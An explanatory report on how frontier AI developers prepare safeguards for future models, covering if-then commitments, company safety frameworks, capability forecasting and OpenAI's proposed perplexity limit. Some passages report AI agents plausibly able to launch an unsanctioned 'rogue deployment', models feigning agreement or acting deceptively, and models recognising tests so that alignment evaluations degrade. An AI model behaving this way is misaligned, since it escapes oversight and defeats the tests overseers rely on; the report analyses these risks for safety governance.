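# Safety practices for AI models that have not yet been built

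## Why developers prepare for models they have not yet built

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI models devote part of their safety work to models that do not exist yet. They write down which abilities in a future model would require stronger protections, design tests for those abilities, and start work on the protections before any model needs them. They focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

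Developers prepare safeguards early because the next model may take only months to build, while a safeguard may take a year or more if it requires hiring a security team, rebuilding computer systems or solving an open research problem. A developer that starts on the safeguard only when a model shows a dangerous ability will have to halt work on the model or continue with one it cannot adequately protect.

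### How a frontier model comes about

Development begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and rewards good results. Staff then test the model for useful and dangerous abilities. Before releasing the model to the public, the company often makes it available to its own staff and systems, which is called internal deployment. In practice the stages overlap, since staff can test and use early versions while training continues.

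Customers can misuse a model only after its release, but a thief can steal it as soon as training starts by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, according to Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says that if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer needs strong information security before it is safe to build the model, and needs monitoring and limits on use before deploying it, even internally.

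Internal use carries its own risk, because companies now let AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) work inside their systems. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results. It concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. This is a tentative judgement about what the agents could have done, but it concerns systems the companies already use.

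### Reasons to start early

The simplest reason is lead time. Karnofsky argues that dangerous abilities could emerge quickly, while the main safeguards take a long time to develop. Users can still "jailbreak" models, which means finding patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules, and he saw no guarantee that researchers would solve this by any particular date. Good security for model weights requires many separate practices, and a weakness in one can defeat the others. Some measures must be finished before training starts. For example, a developer that wants to keep weapons-related material out of the training data must remove it beforehand, because repeating the run to take out a little more would be very expensive.

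Karnofsky gives no measurements of how long safety measures take to build, so his argument rests more on plausibility than on data. His most concrete support is a statement from Anthropic that its security and other safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. If a company can forecast reasonably well when a model will have a dangerous ability, it can work backwards from that date to plan its hiring.

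Even if safeguards were quick to build, developers would still have reason to prepare them early. A model can be stolen during training or misbehave during internal use, and safeguards that are ready only on release day would be too late to help with either.

Money is another reason to prepare early. By the time a model is finished, the developer has paid for it, customers are waiting and competitors may be close behind. The people who must decide whether a worrying test result counts as dangerous then have a financial interest in the answer. A rule written a year earlier, when little was at stake, gives them a standard to apply. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, imagines a rule from 2020 under which developers would pause if an AI model behaved deceptively or feigned agreement with their aims. The post argues that models have since done these things or come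 close, so companies should now pause. The exercise is a little too easy, because the triggers were chosen with knowledge of which ones models had met. But it does show how a result that would once have caused alarm can become ordinary when nobody has written down in advance what it should lead to.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this difficulty as a dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, control becomes costly because groups with an interest in keeping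 the technology have grown up around it.

Before training a frontier model, a developer can change the data, the security plan or the schedule fairly easily, but has no model to test and so cannot prove that the change is necessary. After release, the developer has plenty of evidence, but also many customers whom a change would affect. If the company has published the weights, it cannot recall them.

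Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, and the record since 1980 partly supports him. The *UCLA Law Review* article finds that civil aviation and nuclear power managed their risks well even though engineers could not fully analyse rare accidents in advance. Those industries had relatively few operators, who were technically competent and built in several layers of protection. In the 1970s, biologists paused early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, to assess the danger, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. But the article counts AI among the hard cases because it is a loosely defined technology whose risks depend on how people come to use it.

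Frontier models have diffuse uses, but a small number of companies train them, so control is more practicable before release than afterwards. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's own remedies included keeping options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error and managing its entrenchment. These remedies reduce the harm from wrong predictions and don't require knowing the future.

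### The if-then commitment

The main device that developers have adopted is a promise with a condition attached. METR proposed it in September 2023 under the name responsible scaling policy: a document in which a developer specifies what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go further. Such a policy has five components:

- limits, the observations that would show that further scaling is unsafe;
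- protections, the measures needed to contain the risk;
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early signs of danger;
- response, including readiness to pause if protections fall behind;
- accountability, so that others can check whether the developer keeps its word and changes the policy openly.

Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the policy's most notable feature is a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to build models outpaces its ability to follow its safety procedures.

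Karnofsky's 2024 paper describes the general form of this idea, the if-then commitment, a term he credits to another paper. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them. His example is a model that could talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should not even keep the model.

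Developers have to define the "if" before they can test for it. Karnofsky suggests asking whether a user with a college education but no deep expertise, given perhaps $50,000 and six months, would have more than, say, a 10 percent chance of success. A conclusive experiment is out of the question because volunteers would have to make and release a weapon, so developers use substitutes, from laboratory work with a harmless stand-in to simple question sets. A model that fails an easy substitute is probably not dangerous in this way. Because passing one doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, some developers leave a safety buffer and act before a result shows clear danger.

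The scheme appeals to people who disagree about the future. Those who expect dangerous models soon will expect the commitment to constrain developers soon, while those who think such models are remote will expect it to require little beyond testing. METR made the same case in 2023. Karnofsky and METR also both accepted an exception for a developer whose less careful rivals press ahead, which weakens the commitment when pressure is greatest. Karnofsky had a personal stake in the idea. He had helped METR develop it, and he discloses that his spouse is Anthropic's president and that he has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

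### The spread of company frameworks

Governments took up the idea within a year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. They also agreed to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) examines this clause.

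METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The dangers that the published frameworks cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

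| Element | Frameworks containing it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Elicitation (effort to bring out a model's full ability in tests) | 7 |

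A threshold and a readiness to stop, which make a framework an if-then commitment, are less common than the general parts. The count also covers only whether a framework includes each part, not how strong that part is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

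The texts also change. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. The exact share is uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, but weakenings remained the majority in every check that Zhu ran. Some of these changes may be sensible corrections to early drafts, and Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable. But a promise meant to withstand commercial pressure has to be hard to change.

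### Five kinds of practice

Developers do more than publish frameworks. Their preparations fall into five kinds, each addressing a different part of Collingridge's problem.

1. Thresholds written in advance put off the costly measure until there is evidence for it, but settle beforehand what the evidence must be. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards matched to levels of capability, are of this kind.
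2. Early-warning tests bring the evidence forward, to a point where a model is still short of the dangerous level.
3. Conditions on training apply while the developer can still change course cheaply. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it.
4. Delays to training or release buy time for a safeguard that is late.
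5. Research on future models, such as OpenAI's Superalignment programme on supervising systems more capable than people, tries to make later control possible where no one yet knows how to achieve it.

### The objection from present harms

One objection to preparing for models that have not been built is that it diverts limited safety staff, research money and lawmakers' attention to dangers that may never arrive, while deployed models already contribute to fraud, false information and faulty automated decisions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lends this objection some support. It finds that criminal misuse, damage to public information and risks to critical systems have already caused considerable real harm, whereas the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. It also finds that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries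 it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, which are needed to address present harms.

The same report also contains the best reply, which is to match the response to the harm. Frequent, fast-spreading harms need prompt containment. Harms that are widespread and hard to reverse need tests and thresholds before deployment, because a later response may come too late. Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete disasters and fit badly with damage that builds up through many small incidents. Some work serves both purposes, since resistance to jailbreaks protects users of both current and future models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that it is uncertain whether those who foresee the most extreme risks are right, but that if they are, inaction now would have extremely serious consequences.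 The reply justifies doing both kinds of work, but the objection still applies to how a company should divide a fixed safety budget between them.

### Judging a case

Preparation of this sort can fail at several points, and five questions help to find where.

1. Did the developer specify the measure early, before it had a model whose release depended on the answer?
2. Was the trigger clear enough for two people with the same test results to agree on whether the model had reached it?
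3. Was the safeguard ready in time, which for theft and internal misuse means before release?
4. What did it cost in money, computing power, lost time or harmless requests refused?
5. Did the commitment hold when it came due, or did the developer reinterpret, revise or drop it?

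## Forecasting what the next model will be able to do

A developer that wants a safeguard ready in time needs to estimate what its next model will be able to do, preferably before paying for the training run. It can forecast very well how accurately the model will predict text. It is much harder to infer from that forecast whether the model will have particular abilities, such as writing working software or breaking into a company's network, and the thresholds in safety frameworks are mostly about abilities.

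### Scaling laws

During pretraining, a model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its error at that point is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The average error over many tokens is the loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

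Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and model size. A common way to write the relation is:

L(C) = c + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to measurements. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues left out c and estimated b at about 0.05. With that value, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 11 percent.

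The gains are expensive but regular enough to forecast. A developer trains a series of small, cheap models, fits the curve to their results and extends it to the size it plans to build. The fitted constants hold only for one way of training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2022) showed that earlier models were too big for the amount of text used to train them. The paper's model, Chinchilla, outperformed its predecessor, Gopher, at a quarter of the size and with about the same compute. A better training method can shift the whole curve, and a forecast fitted to the old method will then underestimate the next model.

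The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of its own code that was excluded from the training data. The team fitted a formula to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without looking at partial results, and the finished model's loss was very close to the prediction.

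The team then tried to predict an ability in the same way, using HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model must write a short function that passes automatic tests. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would pass. It set aside the fifteen hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method works only where the small models sometimes succeed, because a pass rate of zero gives nothing to extrapolate. This seriously limits its use for safety work, since the abilities developers most want to foresee are often ones no existing model has.

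OpenAI disclosed a test result that it could not have predicted this way. In the Hindsight Neglect test, a model must judge whether someone made a good bet given the odds, regardless of how the bet turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse because they judged the bet by its outcome. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so a forecast that extended it would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

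### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For instance, GPT-3's scores on simple arithmetic stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities behave like this, a developer could test a series of harmless models and learn almost nothing about the next one.

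Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness with which abilities seem to emerge comes from how tests are scored. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70 percent of the time will produce a correct answer about 3 percent of the time. With 90 percent accuracy per token, it will do so 35 percent of the time, and with 99 percent accuracy, 90 percent of the time. The model's accuracy per token can therefore improve steadily while its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jump mostly disappeared. They also found that more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact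 match and multiple choice.

A finer score may reveal progress that a coarse one hides, which helps researchers who want to extrapolate. This is less reassuring for safety teams, because real tasks are often scored coarsely, so the practical change can be abrupt even when the underlying curve is smooth. An attacker either gets into the network or doesn't, and a laboratory procedure with one wrong step may fail completely.

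Later research has made the problem easier but has not solved it. Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss and found that on several tests performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a certain value, then climbed. The same pattern appeared with continuous scores, which is evidence that the choice of scoring method does not fully explain it. Snell, Wallace, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to estimate at what scale models without that training would begin to succeed. In some cases they could make predictions for models with up to four times the compute. This is useful, but the GPT-4 loss forecast covered a ten-thousandfold increase, and the method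 requires researchers to know which ability to look for.

### Why compute became a weaker guide

People outside a company can rarely measure its models' loss, so for years they used training compute as a rough substitute. Developers use it too, often as effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, and some have used it to decide how often to run safety tests. The substitute worked acceptably while almost all progress came from larger pretraining runs.

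From late 2024 developers added ability in two other ways. They extended RL, using mathematics and programming problems, and they let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more compute each time someone asks a question. A count of pretraining compute does not properly capture either. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. It attributes this to larger gains from work on the later stages of training at the time. This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI does not publish its compute figures. If it is right, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

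### Extending the record of test results

A forecaster can also extend the trend in what finished models do, without considering how developers train them. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about three and a half minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, with the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

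The series has since reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Later estimates in that range can show that a model is very capable, but not whether the trend has sped up or slowed down.

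Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids part of this trouble by combining many benchmarks on one scale, so it can use harder tests to measure progress as models master the easier ones. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 with GPT-4 in 2023 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024. The trend is steady enough to extend by a year with some confidence, but nobody can tell from it what a model scoring 180 will be able to do that a model scoring 167 cannot.

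Single benchmarks are closer to recognisable skills but far more erratic. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 percent when the test launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the standard software and 99.9 percent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. A forecaster had no trend to extend in March, and by September would also have needed to guess which software the model would run with.

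Expert forecasts of AI capabilities have not been reliable. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned predictions from professional forecasters in 2021 and checked them in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters had expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be 12.7 percent by June 2022, but it was 50.3 percent. More recent panels have also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that its median expert was probably still doing so by a substantial amount.

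People inside the companies have information that those panels lack. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). Outsiders could not tell whether that was a forecast or salesmanship. In November 2026, Pachocki published some of the measurements behind his view.

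### The perplexity record

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by Pachocki and published on 22 November 2026, returns to the idea behind scaling laws. He describes pretraining as building a compressor. A model that predicts text well can also store it in less space, since likely tokens need only short codes. In his account, later stages mostly draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Benchmarks become less useful as models master them, but researchers can keep measuring prediction error, which OpenAI has tracked for years as its main sign of progress.

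Pachocki reports log-perplexity, the average error per token. Perplexity is the logarithm's base raised to that number, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens. He does not state which base OpenAI used. Machine-learning software normally uses natural logarithms (base e), but the GPT-4 report plotted loss on company code in bits (base 2), so the table gives both conversions.

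| Point in the record | Log-perplexity (approx.) | Perplexity if natural logs | Perplexity if base 2 | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.88 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models, upper bound | 0.80 | 2.23 | 1.74 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.69 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
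| Expected window | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 1.62 to 1.60 | Unknown |

If the losses use natural logs, the geometric mean of the probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent at a loss of 0.76, and would be about 50 percent in the window. These changes look small because they are averaged over all tokens, and much of any program consists of brackets, repeated names and other tokens that even a weak model can predict. Further improvement has to come mainly from the difficult tokens, which require working out what the program is for.

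Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code, held out from training. OpenAI chose it because its researchers rely on it most. Pachocki concedes in a footnote that code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, and he gives no figures for them.

Commentators drew different lessons from the curve. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that larger and better pretraining still improves models. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed a long flat stretch. He read the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and a steep fall beginning with GPT-5.3. This is compatible with Raschka's point,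 which concerns where the curve is now rather than how it got there.

The flat stretch makes loss less useful as a warning. By METR's figures, the time horizon grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while OpenAI's base models (the models after pretraining) hardly improved at predicting code. A safety team tracking only loss would have seen almost no change during the years in which AI agents became useful.

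Part of the flatness may be measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer and longer tokens, each harder to predict, which would hide some progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI trends, suspected that the graph's shape might be entirely an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

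### What a forecast window can say

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models enter the range from 0.70 to 0.68. That range is 0.06 to 0.08 below the mathematical model's 0.76, about the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He says he does not know what the new capabilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

Such a window has an advantage over a threshold defined by an ability, because a developer can forecast loss from small runs and so can often tell before training starts whether the finished model will fall inside it. The developer could then finish its security work, arrange outside tests and decide on limits for internal use while the plan is still easy to change, which is when Collingridge thought control was easiest. A tester may also miss an ability by failing to find the right prompt, but the loss on a fixed text does not depend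 on prompting.

The window is much less useful for deciding what to prepare for. A security team needs to know whether to defend against automated hacking, help with biological weapons or deception of its own staff, and it cannot tell which from a loss of 0.69. Turning the window into a date requires assumptions about compute and algorithms, which may fail if models start to improve the training methods. A prediction of unnamed "transformative" abilities is also hard to refute, because almost any impressive model in that range would seem to confirm it.

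The evidence for the window is a handful of past cases that people matched with abilities after the fact. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made the same point about the graph more sharply. Du and colleagues' results make loss thresholds plausible in general, but they concern known tests on much weaker models. For the mathematical breakthrough at 0.76, Pachocki offers no comparison in which only the base model changed. Mowshowitz accepts his account of what happened but questions whether lower perplexity caused it, since many things were improving at the same time.

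Another difficulty is that the floor is unknown. If perfect prediction of OpenAI's code would still leave a loss of 0.5, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes about 31 percent of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.6, the same step removes half. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, reductions in loss would become more dangerous as they get smaller, and a developer that assumed equal reductions bring equal gains in capability would leave too small a safety margin.

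### The case for a common limit

Pachocki published because he was worried about the speed of AI progress. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and the 0.76 model began answering them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. Models would then find improvements that lower the loss of their successors, and those successors would find more. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring as well, but not fast enough to keep up.

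This forecast relies on an analogy with mathematics, but Pachocki acknowledges an important difference, that pretraining research depends more on experiments, so ideas alone may not be enough. He answers that the field has often overlooked simple insights for years. In another footnote, he attributes OpenAI's steep progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, though models have contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest ones. By his account, then, the feedback he fears had begun but was not yet the main cause of the acceleration.

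He proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate models in the next range, and on how to attack one another's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe), before anyone first uses such a model. They would also commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects current alignment tests to degrade further as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

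This takes the form of an if-then commitment, with a number in place of a described ability. A number should leave less room for argument, which has been a weakness of the company frameworks. But Pachocki does not give the number. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and he does not propose that range as the limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays from Reuters that the proposal also does not specify the milestone in the other half of the commitment, how to measure it or who would verify it.

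### Weaknesses of perplexity as a limit

Pachocki lists four problems with perplexity: companies measure it on different data, it doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Google DeepMind researchers have added that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. That objection matters less here, since Pachocki presents perplexity as a sign of general capability, not truthfulness.

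Loss per token is hard to compare between companies because their tokenizers divide text differently. Suppose one developer's tokenizer cuts the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens than another's. If the two models predict the whole text equally well, a loss of 0.70 per token for the model with more tokens corresponds to about 0.78 for the model with fewer. That difference is as large as the distance from the mathematical model to the far end of the window. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text removes this problem. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies may need to report this measure, called bits per byte.

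Microsoft could skip the conversion. Suleyman announced that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz quotes him explaining that the two companies use the same tokenizer and that OpenAI had given permission to use its data, which he called a special case. The result shows that two developers can compare their models directly when one trusts the other with the test. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders cannot check figures that come from private code. A public test set, however, would soon end up in some developer's training data.

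Omitting later training is probably the most damaging weakness. Ivanov estimates its size in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured how well their base models predicted recent text, then fitted a straight-line relation between a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. With perplexity held fixed, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the frontier of models with published weights rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52 percent of the second, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent.

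If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that it may not, because the companies he studied were free to improve pretraining, whereas companies under a cap would move money and staff into RL and longer reasoning and might find more there. He adds that halving the speed could still be worthwhile, or even the right amount. A cap on perplexity alone would therefore slow developers down without stopping them at any particular level of danger, which may be why Pachocki asks for "other measurements" as well.

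Ord objected that testing on code makes recent models look better than they are, because developers now train them more heavily on code. Ivanov computed perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and his main result barely changed with the choice of text. This makes the use of code look less like a serious flaw, though it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's particular curve is sound.

A limit would also change developers' incentives, because a company near it would gain from keeping its model's perplexity high. Pachocki argues that perplexity has proved reliable over time, as research teams have worked hard to lower it and general ability has improved as it fell. Ivanov gives a deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, since it gives zero probability to something that does occur, yet there would be no limit on how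 capable it could be. Subtler tricks might be hard to detect. Because developers have so far been trying to lower perplexity, their experience gives little evidence of how well it would track ability if they wanted to keep it high.

Several people who study these risks still supported publication. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural quantity to track and base limits on, and urged other companies to publish theirs. A colleague of hers, writing in a personal capacity, thought it was a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on loss would capture but a limit on compute would miss.

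### Altman and Brockman's essay

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published an essay for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore say there should be limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Developers, they say, should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

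They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations. They write that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability (how reliably people can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions), because more capable models have become harder to monitor. In his accompanying post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman separates this near-term constraint from the question of how much smarter than people AI should ever become, which he leaves to society.

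In the essay's scheme, perplexity would determine when developers stop and check, and monitorability would determine whether they may continue. Monitorability is the harder part of the scheme and also the less developed, since it has no agreed scale. Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting any such standard will take judgement, which brings back some of the discretion that a numerical limit was meant to remove.

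Their argument for acting jointly rests on OpenAI's own experience. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the essay does not specify where the first limit lies, name anyone to check compliance or set a consequence for breaking the rule. The commentator Stephen Downes (2026), in a short comment with the same title as the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

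That goes a little too far, since OpenAI has published figures it would normally keep secret and has named a kind of evidence that ought to hold it back. But until the limit has a number, no one can say that the company has crossed it. Other developers have not supplied a number either. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found that no other developer had agreed to the limit when Pachocki first proposed it. Microsoft's later support was for sharing pretraining results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure, but he wants the law to set the limits. Anthropic had published no comparable figures by the end of November, and Mowshowitz thinks securities rules following its stock-market listing may have made it hard to do so before 14 December.

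## Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

A developer that cannot forecast dangerous abilities can still test for them often and act before a model reaches a dangerous level. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, built its safety policy on this approach. It published the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy. That made it the third frontier developer with such a document, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk.

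### Critical capability levels

Google's staff identify the ways a model could cause severe harm and work out the minimum abilities it would need to do so, which they call a critical capability level (CCL). A model at a CCL may pose a heightened risk unless Google adds safeguards. Google had rewritten most of the 2024 levels by version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Domain | Levels in May 2024 | Levels in April 2026 |
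|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Helps a non-expert develop known biological threats, or an expert develop new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale"; also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, or lets an amateur carry out sophisticated ones | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
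| AI research | Could greatly speed up research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or fully automate it cheaply | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, or can replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
| Autonomy | Acquires resources and runs copies of itself on rented hardware | No separate level |
| Manipulation | None | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) |

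The newer definitions are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to test. Two testers could probably agree on whether a model can break into a poorly defended company by itself. Deciding whether it adds expected harm at severe scale also requires estimating how many attackers would use it and how good society's defences are.

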